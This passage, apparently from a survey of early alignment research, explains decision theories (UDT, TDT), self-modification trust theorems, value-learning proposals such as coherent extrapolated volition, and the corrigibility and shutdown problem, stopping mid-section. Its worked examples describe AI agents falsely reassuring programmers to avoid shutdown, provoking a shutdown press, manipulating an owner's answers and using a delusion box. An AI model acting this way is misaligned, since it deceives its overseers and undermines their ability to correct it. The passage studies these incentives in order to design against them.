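Such problems can arise without a superhuman predictor. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against an exact copy of itself, with the payoffs used for FairBot. The causal agent assigns a fixed probability p that its copy will cooperate. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects, and so does the copy. Each gets 1, but would have got 2 if both had cooperated. The result is similar if the opponent matches the agent's choice only nine times in ten, as an AI's programmers might if they could predict it well.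 Cooperating then yields 1.8 on average (0.9 × 2), and defecting yields 1.2 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3).

A predictable agent is also open to extortion. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher who can read an agent's source code considers releasing a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The cautious researcher will release the virus only if the agent is certain to pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays because $100 million is the smaller loss, so the researcher releases it, whereas an agent known to refuse would never face the demand.

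EDT also has problems. Suppose an evidential agent believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the agent has the letter, it pays, because paying would mean there is no scandal, even though the payment has no effect on the scandal. An agent disposed to pay loses $100 million 99.6 per cent of the time and $150 million otherwise, for an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent disposed to refuse. The evidential agent would therefore want to bind itself to refuse before any letter arrives.

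### Whether failing the test matters

Many philosophers defend two-boxing even though they accept that two-boxers end up poorer. They argue that the Predictor rewards irrationality, as it might reward people for believing that the sky is green. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes this position in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he discusses a version in which both boxes are transparent. He calls taking both boxes the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more, but he grants that most people who do so leave with $1,000, while most who take only one box leave with $1 million.

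In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, hold that it can be rational to want to change how one decides. Yudkowsky and Soares find this hard to accept, since it could mean hiding decision theory textbooks from one's family in case they adopted the correct theory and did worse.

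The two sides are partly answering different questions. Soares and Fallenstein grant that if someone could reprogram one of two identical agents after the copying, CDT would be right to have it defect. They deny only that a designer should write a program that uses CDT and will later meet its own copy. A philosopher can reasonably care most about the single act, with everything else held fixed. But the designer of a self-modifying machine must choose which program to write, and a decision rule that the machine would discard is a poor choice whatever one thinks about rationality.

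### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky summarised his unpublished alternative in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* in August 2009 and wrote it up at length the following year. A timeless agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out. The Predictor has to work out what that computation will return, so its forecast matches the agent's choice, much as two calculators that multiply the same numbers must show the same result. If the output is "only B", the Predictor's forecast was "only B" too and the box is full, so the agent takes one box. For the same reason, it cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

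The theory does not treat every correlation this way. In a case Yudkowsky uses, a study finds that 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before 50, against 10 per cent of those who don't. A second study finds that a gene causes both the abscesses and the liking for gum. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, against 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum therefore lowers the risk in both groups, though news that a friend has taken it up would be alarming because it suggests the friend has the gene. A simple evidential agent avoids gum, but the causal and timeless agents chew it because the gene does not depend on what anyone decides.

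A causal agent would want to commit in advance to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it has no reason to commit to avoiding gum. On both problems, the timeless agent does what the causal agent would have chosen in advance. Yudkowsky argued that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems if they could.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's March 2009 puzzle, *Counterfactual Mugging*, involves a bet that the agent has already lost. Nesov set the stakes at $100 and $10,000, but the version below, with smaller sums, is now common. Omega, a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the $10.

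Paying now gains you nothing. Before the toss, however, the two policies were worth

EU(pay) = ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

EU(refuse) = $0.

Causal and evidential agents refuse to pay once they have seen the coin, because they then give no weight to the tails case. Both would have agreed beforehand to pay, so both have a motive to rewrite themselves. An agent that takes only box B in Newcomb's problem can still have this motive, because it comes from discarding the cases that an observation rules out. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes the timeless theory's answer as undefined. A timeless agent has the same motive to rewrite itself if it updates on the coin before it decides.

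Readers of Nesov's post resisted paying. One imagined "No-mega", who gives $100 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Another calculated that if p is the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying is worth 45(1 − p) and refusing is worth 100p, so an agent should be a payer only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. The right policy therefore depends entirely on the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. In the original puzzle, Omega certainly exists, so the calculation still favours paying.

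The more persistent objection was that the coin has already landed, so the person who pays the $10 gets nothing for it. This is true. The case for paying is that a designer, or the agent itself before the toss, would choose a program that pays. Someone who cares only about the world they now know to be real has no comparable reason to pay.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai had grown tired of waiting for Yudkowsky's theory to appear. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), he combined ideas from the LessWrong discussions into a theory of his own, soon known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent is a program S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. It treats the world as another program, which calls S in various places. For each possible Y, it works out how the world program would run if S returned Y on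 input X, then picks the Y with the highest expected utility. If several programs might describe its world, it weights them by their prior probabilities.

The agent keeps considering possibilities that its observations have excluded. In counterfactual mugging, it uses the input "heads" to choose its output, but it still counts the effect of that output on the calculation Omega makes if the coin lands tails, so it pays. Demski compares this to utilitarianism among one's possible selves, where the self who sees heads gives up $10 because the self who would have seen tails gains $100.

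The agent still acts as if it learns from evidence where it should. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must give the probability of red before each draw. It first says 1/2 and, after a red ball, 4/9. The program has no step that revises a probability. The agent answers with the share of red balls left because that scores best on average over all the orders in which the balls could come out.

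*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) distinguishes two changes within this idea. To act as it would have committed itself to act, an agent must choose its decision rule instead of the single decision, and it must stop conditioning on what it has observed. Suppose box B in Newcomb's problem is transparent and the agent sees $1 million in it. The agent then needs both changes, because if it takes the money as given, changing its rule will seem to make no difference.

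Dai left two large problems open. One is how to build the "mathematical intuition" that the agent needs to estimate what follows from S returning Y. The other is how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### Two buttons

In February 2010 Dai found a fault in his own theory. Demski illustrates this fault with an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

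Pressing green twice is best. But the agent picks one output at a time, and its two inputs differ because only one includes the information that this is the second try. Let q be the probability it assigns to pressing green on the other try. Pressing green then has an expected value of 10q dollars and pressing red 5(1 − q) dollars, so the agent presses red whenever q is less than 1/3. If it expects to press red both times, it presses red both times and gets $5.

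Dai had assumed that choosing each action well would add up to choosing the best overall strategy. His repair was to choose the whole strategy at once. The original theory became UDT 1.0 and the repaired one UDT 1.1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the new rule as a search for the mapping f from inputs to outputs that maximises

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. On receiving X, the agent returns f(X). In the button game there are four mappings, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent presses green.

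The repair requires a great deal of computation. An agent with two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps has 1,023 situations to plan for and 2¹⁰²³ strategies to compare, or about 10³⁰⁸. *UDT1.01* points out that nobody can do much better without restricting the environment, because an environment might reward one exact strategy and punish every other.

### A model of self-modifying actions

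A UDT agent seems to have no reason to modify itself, since it already takes the action it would have wanted to commit to. Nobody published a proof of this until March 2025, when Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport gave several theorems in *Understanding Trust*.

In their model, a policy π assigns an action to each observation. Some actions are self-modifying, which means they force the policy to take particular actions at other observations. Each self-modifying action has a double that looks the same from outside but doesn't force any other action. For example, if a robot can solder a wire on Monday that will make it open a valve on Tuesday, the double is to make the same movements with the soldering iron without changing the wiring.

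One can take any policy, replace each self-modifying action with its double, and write the forced actions directly into the policy. Repeating this until no self-modification is left produces the effective policy, eff(π). Under this policy, the robot pretends to solder on Monday and opens the valve on Tuesday by its own decision. Demski and colleagues assume that the procedure always ends in a single policy, which rules out endless loops of modifications and any modification that might fail.

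They also require the environment to be fair. A fair environment may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk elsewhere, but not for being written in C++ or for the way it thinks. Without a condition like this, no theorem is possible, because the environment could punish agents for leaving themselves unchanged. Formally, two policies with the same effective policy must have the same expected utility.

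The theorem for UDT 1.1 follows almost immediately. For any policy π that includes self-modification, eff(π) includes none, so eff(π) is its own effective policy. π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, and by fairness they are equally good. Since there is always an equally good policy without self-modification, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent makes a single choice that covers every situation, so it has no later decisions to trust. A real agent has to think afresh when it meets a new situation, and the Vingean principle requires it to trust that later thinking without knowing the result.

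### Trusting a choice one has not yet made

UDT 1.0 makes its decisions one at a time, which suits the principle better, but it falls into traps like the button game, where it would have good reason to change itself. If it expected to press red on the second try, it would pay for a device that forced the second press to be green. A theorem therefore has to exclude such traps. Demski and colleagues first excluded them by assuming that whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. The proof then works, but they called the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to the agent believing that its decisions are good.

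Their third theorem replaces it with five assumptions, which are easiest to follow with the robot:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each modification changes what the robot does at exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Soldering the wire is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder it and then opening the valve on Tuesday anyway.
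- **Faith in the best pair.** Consider the best combination of a Monday action and a Tuesday action. If the robot learns only that on Tuesday it will do whatever belongs to that combination, it can choose a Monday action that it expects to be worth at least as much as the combination itself.
- **Coordination.** The robot is certain that the Tuesday action which looks best on its own is also the one in the best combination.
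- **Knowledge of its own procedure.** It is certain that on Tuesday it will do whatever looks best by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it may not know what that is.

The argument compares soldering with the best ordinary action on Monday:

1. By fairness, soldering is worth the same as pretending on Monday and opening the valve on Tuesday.
2. That combination is worth no more than the best combination.
3. By faith in the best pair, the best combination is worth no more than a well-chosen ordinary action on Monday, given that Tuesday's action is whichever one belongs to it.
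4. By coordination, "whichever one belongs to the best combination" can be replaced with "whichever one looks best on its own".
5. The robot already knows that it will do whatever looks best on its own, so this condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of its best ordinary action on Monday.

Some action that leaves the robot as it is is therefore worth at least as much as soldering. The robot reasons about the rule it will use to decide and, unlike the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, does not have to foresee what it will do. It needs only expectations, not proofs, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

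The assumptions are still demanding. The theorem covers only modifications that change one response to one observation, which is much less than adopting a new architecture. Demski and colleagues think they could relax this limit considerably but not remove it for agents that learn, since an agent never sees the full results of a change that affects infinitely many later choices. The theorem also assumes coordination, which the button game violates, so it applies only to agents already free of such problems.

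They single out faith in the best pair as a weakness. The robot need not know what it will do on Tuesday, but it must estimate the value of that action as well as if it did know. They compare this to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the robot to have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's self-describing probability function could provide these without contradiction, but no computer can run it.

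### Agents that have not finished thinking

A limited agent faces a further problem, because UDT depends on the agent's earliest beliefs. A logical inductor can start with almost any beliefs, so there is little reason to honour the commitments it would have made at the start.

Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to explain what they would like instead. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, and Omega makes several practice tosses in front of you before the toss that counts. If Omega responds to tails by considering what you would have done after the practice tosses you actually saw, you should learn from them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11, the point at which a likely loss of $10 cancels an unlikely gain of $100. If Omega instead averages your behaviour over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and treat the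 coin as fair. UDT 1.1 learns from the practice tosses exactly when Omega takes them into account.

They want a limited agent to treat its own calculations similarly, using what it has worked out unless it has a good reason not to, but they have no theory that achieves this. One difficulty is defining what such an agent observes. Its beliefs change as it thinks, so its whole state of belief has to serve as an observation, but a sentence listing every current probability is longer than any sentence to which the agent has yet assigned a probability.

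In 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxed the requirement that the agent know the value of its future best action. Suppose its estimate can fall short by up to ε. The argument uses this assumption only once, in step 3, and the later steps are exact equalities. The error therefore carries through unchanged, and the agent prefers a modification to its best ordinary action by at most ε. If the agent is also slightly unsure about coordination and about its own procedure, those errors are simply added:

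E(modify) ≤ E(best ordinary action) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

This is much milder than the exponential growth that Tětek and colleagues found. But their agents went through long chains of successors, and the new result still assumes that one modification cannot force another.

The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from its rewards. Under suitable conditions its average error approaches zero, but this can happen even if the agent never stops making mistakes. For example, an agent that makes one mistake at each square-numbered round makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 rounds, a rate of 1 per cent, and the rate keeps falling. This is a weak assurance for a machine that might ruin its goals with one bad change.

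One of the conditions is that the agent can infer nothing from what it does in one situation about what it will do in another. Otherwise a better action can look worse. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent chooses in the other situation, and action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if the agent finds that A always goes with the bad case and B with the good one, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8.

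The paper offers two ways to do without this condition. The agent can check that its chosen action is the best one whatever it does elsewhere, but it may then settle for a policy that is not the best available. Or it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. It never has to modify itself irreversibly to learn the value of doing so, because fairness lets it try the harmless double together with the action that the modification would have forced. This protects the agent's program but not its surroundings, since some combinations of ordinary actions may be disastrous the first time the agent tries them.

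Some alignment researchers doubt that a machine must be able to approve changes to its whole way of reasoning. Designers could instead keep the top level fixed, such as the learning algorithm, and let everything the machine learns change. Deep learning already works roughly like this, since training changes a network's weights while the training algorithm stays the same. Such a system might become very capable, and its designers could look for evidence about what it learns without first solving the problem of self-trust.

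Defenders of the tiling approach reply that nobody knows how to be sure that such learning won't produce an agent inside the system with its own preferences about self-improvement. They add that proofs about where learning eventually leads are of limited use because interesting systems would take too long to get there. A fixed top level would still remove much of the difficulty, but only while people rather than the machine decide when to replace it.

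## Saying which goals the machine should have

The work on trust and decision theory takes the agent's utility function as given. The programme's other question was what that function should contain. From 2004 onwards, most proposals had the machine use some procedure to find out what people value, because the researchers doubted that anyone could write those values down.

### The trouble with a list

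In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky argued against giving the machine a few moral principles, however good they sounded. Suppose that a sum of 245 components could express everything people care about, and that ten commandments somehow gave the machine rough copies of the first ten. It would give no weight to the other 235, so it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky thought even this was optimistic, because human listeners need their own motives and common sense to understand a commandment as its author intended. A machine that lacked both could satisfy the wording in ways the author never imagined. A list also provides no way to correct its authors' mistakes, and a machine that keeps its goals will keep those mistakes.

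People are also unreliable at reporting their own values. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard describes an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two faces and said which they preferred. The experimenters sometimes handed them the other photograph, and many of the men readily explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard draws a comparison with machine translation, where programs that learn from huge samples of real language do better than rules written by linguists.

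Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI might learn values by watching people, asking them questions or scanning their brains. But what people say they want often rests on mistakes, so Yudkowsky did not want the machine simply to do what they say.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B, so giving him box A follows his instructions but does not help him. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

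Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity. The machine would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. Knowing more corrects Fred's belief about the boxes. Thinking faster gives him the plan he would have found after another week. Becoming more the person he wishes he were removes desires he disowns. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the extrapolation leaves out the murder. Because people would mature together, the machine also has to model how they influence each other.

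Yudkowsky described the quality of an extrapolation by three quantities:

- Spread: how much the result depends on chance, or on things the machine cannot compute.
- Muddle: how far the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana but complain if nobody offered one.
- Distance: how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The machine acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. This is not a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to prevent things than to bring them about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, that may justify protecting existing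 cheesecakes but not filling the world with more.

Yudkowsky meant all this only as a starting point. The machine would determine what procedure people want it to use, and the answer might be a different procedure or no AI at all. In a mailing-list message of June 2004, he explained that the collective volition is the function that determines what the AI's code should be, not something outside the AI that the AI tries to satisfy. Within two days of writing the essay, he decided that his rules about agreement might make the starting procedure too hard to replace, and he made them optional.

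The essay does not define the extrapolation. The AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. Yudkowsky called spread, muddle and distance ad hoc and gave no way to measure them, so there is no way to tell how much muddle outweighs a given amount of conviction. He also did not say whether Fred should learn the facts before or after he becomes the person he wishes he were, although the order could change the result.

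### Whose wishes count, and whether they agree

Programmers have great power over the outcome when they choose whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda terrorists who were building an AI and sincerely feared ruining the future. He would tell them not to trust their present selves and to include everyone, and he thought they would have to give him the same advice, since they could not persuade him to include only Muslims. He therefore started with all living humans and left them to decide whether to include chimpanzees. The argument works only for builders who already suspect they might be wrong, and Yudkowsky set aside those who want to rule the world.

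Some readers asked why the AI should not grant each person's wishes separately. Yudkowsky replied that a collective procedure can decide to hand power to individuals, but individuals who each control only their own share can never change how control is divided. He also worried that extrapolating a six-month-old's mind alone might produce something no parent would recognise, because that mind contains no plan to become an adult.

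A collective procedure may not protect minorities. If 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility but refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three of any ten rights wrong. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he also wrote that something about even a good future would horrify us, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. The judge's horror would therefore be weak evidence that anything had gone wrong.

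People's extrapolated wishes might also fail to agree. Yudkowsky expected some agreement because many disputes rest on factual errors or poor reasoning, and because hatreds between rival groups cancel out while goodwill towards everyone adds up. These are good reasons to expect less disagreement than there is now, but they do not show that people with different basic values would come to agree. If no reasonable version of the procedure produced agreement, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely, though this would still leave the machine without a goal.

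No computer could simulate billions of lives exactly, but Yudkowsky argued that an approximation would be enough, because the machine needs to predict a population rather than each person. For example, the machine might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would favour some proposal under a perfect extrapolation. He left open what to do if a sufficiently accurate model of a person would itself be a person.

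The later article *What is ambitious value learning?* separates defining the behaviour we want from computing it, and accepts definitions that would need infinite computing power. CEV does not meet even this standard, because someone with an infinitely fast computer would still not know what program to run.

### Dewey's value learners

In 2011 Daniel Dewey, who later attended the April 2013 workshop, wrote down a formula for an agent that is uncertain about its own goal. As LessWrong's *Value learning* relates, he first argued against training the agent by reward, because it would maximise the reward even where this diverged from what people wanted. He proposed instead to give it many candidate utility functions, with a probability for each. In simplified form, the value of an action a is

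V(a) = Σ P(h | a) · [Σ P(U | h) · U(h)],

where the outer sum runs over every possible complete history h of actions and observations, and the inner sum over every candidate U. The agent scores each possible future by the utility functions that would look right if that future came about.

*Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. Suppose the drone assigns a 60 per cent probability to the owner wanting the sandwich at work, and that a delivery is worth 1 in the right place and 0 in the wrong one. Flying straight to work then has an expected value of 0.6, and flying straight home 0.4. If the drone can phone the owner first, the sandwich gets cold, which lowers the value by 0.05, but it goes to the right place. Phoning is therefore worth 0.95, so the drone phones, although nothing in its program rewards asking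 questions.

The hard part is P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence about values, which the designers must supply. The history h includes the drone's own actions, so a bad rule gives it a reason to tamper with the evidence. Suppose phoning is free, and deliveries to work succeed only 70 per cent of the time while deliveries home always succeed. An honest call is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82. If the rule treats whatever the owner says as proof, talking the owner into saying "home" is worth 1. A better rule would not count an answer obtained this way as evidence. The probabilities would stay at 60 per cent for work and 40 per cent for home, and the drone could expect at most 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so it would make the honest call.

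In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong worked out when agents have this motive to interfere with their own learning, and constructed an agent without it. But a rule that the agent cannot manipulate must still identify the right values, and Dewey's formula does not include a method for doing so.

### Goals that lose their meaning

A machine may also lose its goal without anyone changing it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered a machine that understands classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. De Blanc, who worked at the Singularity Institute, called the things and states in a model its ontology, and this situation an ontological crisis. The machine cannot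 plan until it has translated its goal into the new model.

He looked for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several with different probabilities. A new state then gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. To find a good φ, he also looked for a map back, φ⁻¹, and required that each model could be used to simulate the other. For each action, this means that

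φ⁻¹ · T₀ · φ ≈ T₁,

where T₀ and T₁ are the tables of probabilities for moving between states in the old and new models. In words, translating a state into the old model, predicting what the action does there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting in the new model. He required the same in the other direction, and a similar match for what the agent would see. A computer searched for the two maps with the smallest total error.

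In his test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The third column below shows the values given by the best map from ten searches. The last column shows the values the same map gives if the goal is instead to stand on the third of the four squares.

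| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as common sense suggests. With the other goal, it would go to the fourth square. That is correct if its designers meant "next to the right end" and wrong if they meant "third from the left". The map gives the same result in both cases, because it depends only on the structure of the two models and not on why the designers chose the goal.

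De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and takes too long to compute for large models. He wanted to raise the question, and others took it up. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong treated such crises as the extreme end of a range that begins with a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), tried a series of ways to train an AI to reveal what it knows, and found that the same problem was a counterexample to them.

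### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard developed a rival approach outside MIRI, although by 2015 he also listed the institute as an affiliation. He began with the "delusion box" of Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, a device that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. They argued that an agent which maximises a reward signal will use the box to set the signal to its maximum. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent should first learn a model q of its environment from its history h, and then calculate utility from the states of that model:

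u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible sequence of hidden states of the world.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 each time it predicts the next value correctly. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it uses the delusion box, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it does not use the box.

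Hibbard showed this with examples but did not prove it for agents in general. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the model would gain nothing by continuing to observe. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that some utility functions over states reward delusion directly, for instance if the state includes the agent's perceived reward. Hibbard replied that his functions were different in spirit.

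The designers also have to describe things in a model the agent has not yet learned. Hibbard suggested giving the agent text, images and recordings to match against the model. If nothing matches, the agent has no usable goal, so de Blanc's problem remains.

In his 2015 book, Hibbard used this framework to judge outcomes by human values. One system learns a model of the world, including its people, without acting. A second system then asks the model of each person to rate possible futures between 0 and 1. If the ratings came from people as they would be in each future, the agent could raise them by changing the people. Useful work might earn 0.7, while brain surgery that left someone delighted with everything would earn 1 from the patient afterwards but perhaps 0.05 from the same person today. Hibbard therefore fixed the time at which people judge:

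U(future) = (1/n) · Σ f(r_d),

where n is the number of people and r_d is the rating that person d, with their present values, gives to the future. This corrects the error he had admitted in his 2001 proposal.

The function f gives more credit for raising a low rating than for raising a high one. Hibbard considered counting only the lowest rating, following the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst off. But if nothing could satisfy one person, the agent would then have no reason to help anyone else. People who die stay in the average with a rating of 0, so the agent cannot raise the average by killing dissatisfied people.

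Unlike CEV, this proposal needs no idealised versions of people, but it accepts their present prejudices. Hibbard wanted the agent to relearn human values regularly, because he thought it would be catastrophic for AI to serve outdated ones. An agent that maximises its present utility has a motive to prevent the relearning, which must therefore be part of its design and not an action it can skip. He also acknowledged that no computer in this universe could evaluate his equations exactly.

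### How much became mathematics

The work on trust produced exactly specified agents and theorems about what they can and cannot approve. The work on goals produced much less. De Blanc's criterion is exact, but he tested it only on the corridor example. Dewey and Hibbard wrote exact formulas but did not supply the hardest part, which is the rule for evidence about values in Dewey's formula and an accurate model of every person in Hibbard's. The CEV essay contains no definition precise enough to prove a theorem from.

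MIRI recognised the imbalance. Soares and Fallenstein called a solution to value learning "vital", but their agenda could only review early attempts at one. They posed de Blanc's problem for a goal much simpler than human welfare, the amount of diamond in the world. Chemists can define diamond by how its atoms are arranged, but an AI's model of the world might be any program that predicts its observations, and nobody knew how to tell which parts of an arbitrary program represented atoms. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*, which MIRI released in January 2015, discussed teaching values by labelled examples and again mostly listed open problems.

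A commenter on *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* questioned whether research should begin with changes of ontology. As the commenter understood it, MIRI thought studying them was a sensible way to approach the whole problem because any solution would have to deal with them. The commenter wanted to see a credible way to infer a person's goals, even one that assumed complete knowledge of how that person would behave, and doubted that work on ontology would help with this. The diamond example supports the doubt, since it starts from an exact definition of diamond and nobody has an exact definition of human welfare.

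## Building an agent that accepts correction

Since nobody could define human welfare exactly, a machine's first goals would almost certainly contain mistakes, and an agent that maximises utility would resist having them corrected. MIRI's researchers therefore looked for a way to build an agent that would let its makers correct it. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would have to solve this problem themselves rather than leave it to an AI. A program with poor vision could still do good work on computer vision, but if a program had a motive to deceive its programmers, they could not trust it to design one without that motive.

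Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent "corrigible" if it has at least these four properties:

- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps them.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds other agents, so it builds only agents that are corrigible too.

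An agent that is unsure of its goal will not necessarily accept correction. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by complaining when it misbehaves. The machine will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but the programmers' mistake was telling it to maximise satisfaction.

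Adding penalties for deception does not solve the problem either. The agent still gains by misleading its programmers, so it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent with no motive to resist correction.

### The shutdown problem

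They studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes one action, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a second action. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal task and may contain errors, while U_S rewards shutting down safely. The problem is to combine them into one function U that meets five requirements:

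1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

As MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced, none of the proposals they examined met all the requirements.

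The obvious proposal, to use U_N if the button stays unpressed and U_S if someone presses it, can give the agent a reason to manipulate its programmers. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of U_N from honest work, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its programmers will press the button. For 1 unit of effort, it can falsely reassure them, which lowers the chance to 1 per cent, or provoke them, which raises it to 99 per cent. The table gives the expected utility of each action for two possible values of shutting down.

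| First action | Chance of a press | U_N if unpressed | Total if shutdown is worth 1 | Total if shutdown is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 20% | 10 | 8.2 | 28 |
| Reassure falsely | 1% | 9 | **8.92** | 9.91 |
| Provoke | 99% | 9 | 1.08 | **99.09** |

If shutdown is worth too little to the agent, it deceives its programmers to keep running, and if shutdown is worth too much, it may do deliberate harm to make them press the button. A value of 10 would work here, but no fixed value keeps working as the agent's prospects change. An agent that unexpectedly won a lottery would have more to lose from shutdown and would again want to prevent it.

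### Utility indifference

The proposed remedy recalculates the value of shutdown for each action. It comes from *Utility indifference* (2010), in which Armstrong imagined an AI wired to explosives and a person with a finger on the detonator. An AI that wants to survive has to gain control of the detonator before it misbehaves. If it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, gaining control would only complicate its plans. Armstrong worked out the mathematics for a random event whose probability the AI cannot change, preferably a quantum measurement.

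Soares and colleagues adapted the method to the button. If the programmers press it after the agent has taken action a, the agent's utility is U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E(U_N | unpressed, a) − E(U_S | pressed, a).

The first term gives the agent what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down. Suppose shutdown is worth 1. For honest work, f = 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent expects 10 whether or not the programmers press the button. For either kind of manipulation, f = 9 − 1 = 8, so it expects 9 in both cases and therefore prefers to work honestly. The correction f does not depend on the agent's second action, so after a press the agent still does best by shutting down.

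This meets the first requirement, and the agent will no longer pay even the smallest cost just to change the chance of a press. But its expected utility for any action is now

E(U) = E(U_N | unpressed, a),

which means that it chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

### Why its successors may ignore the button

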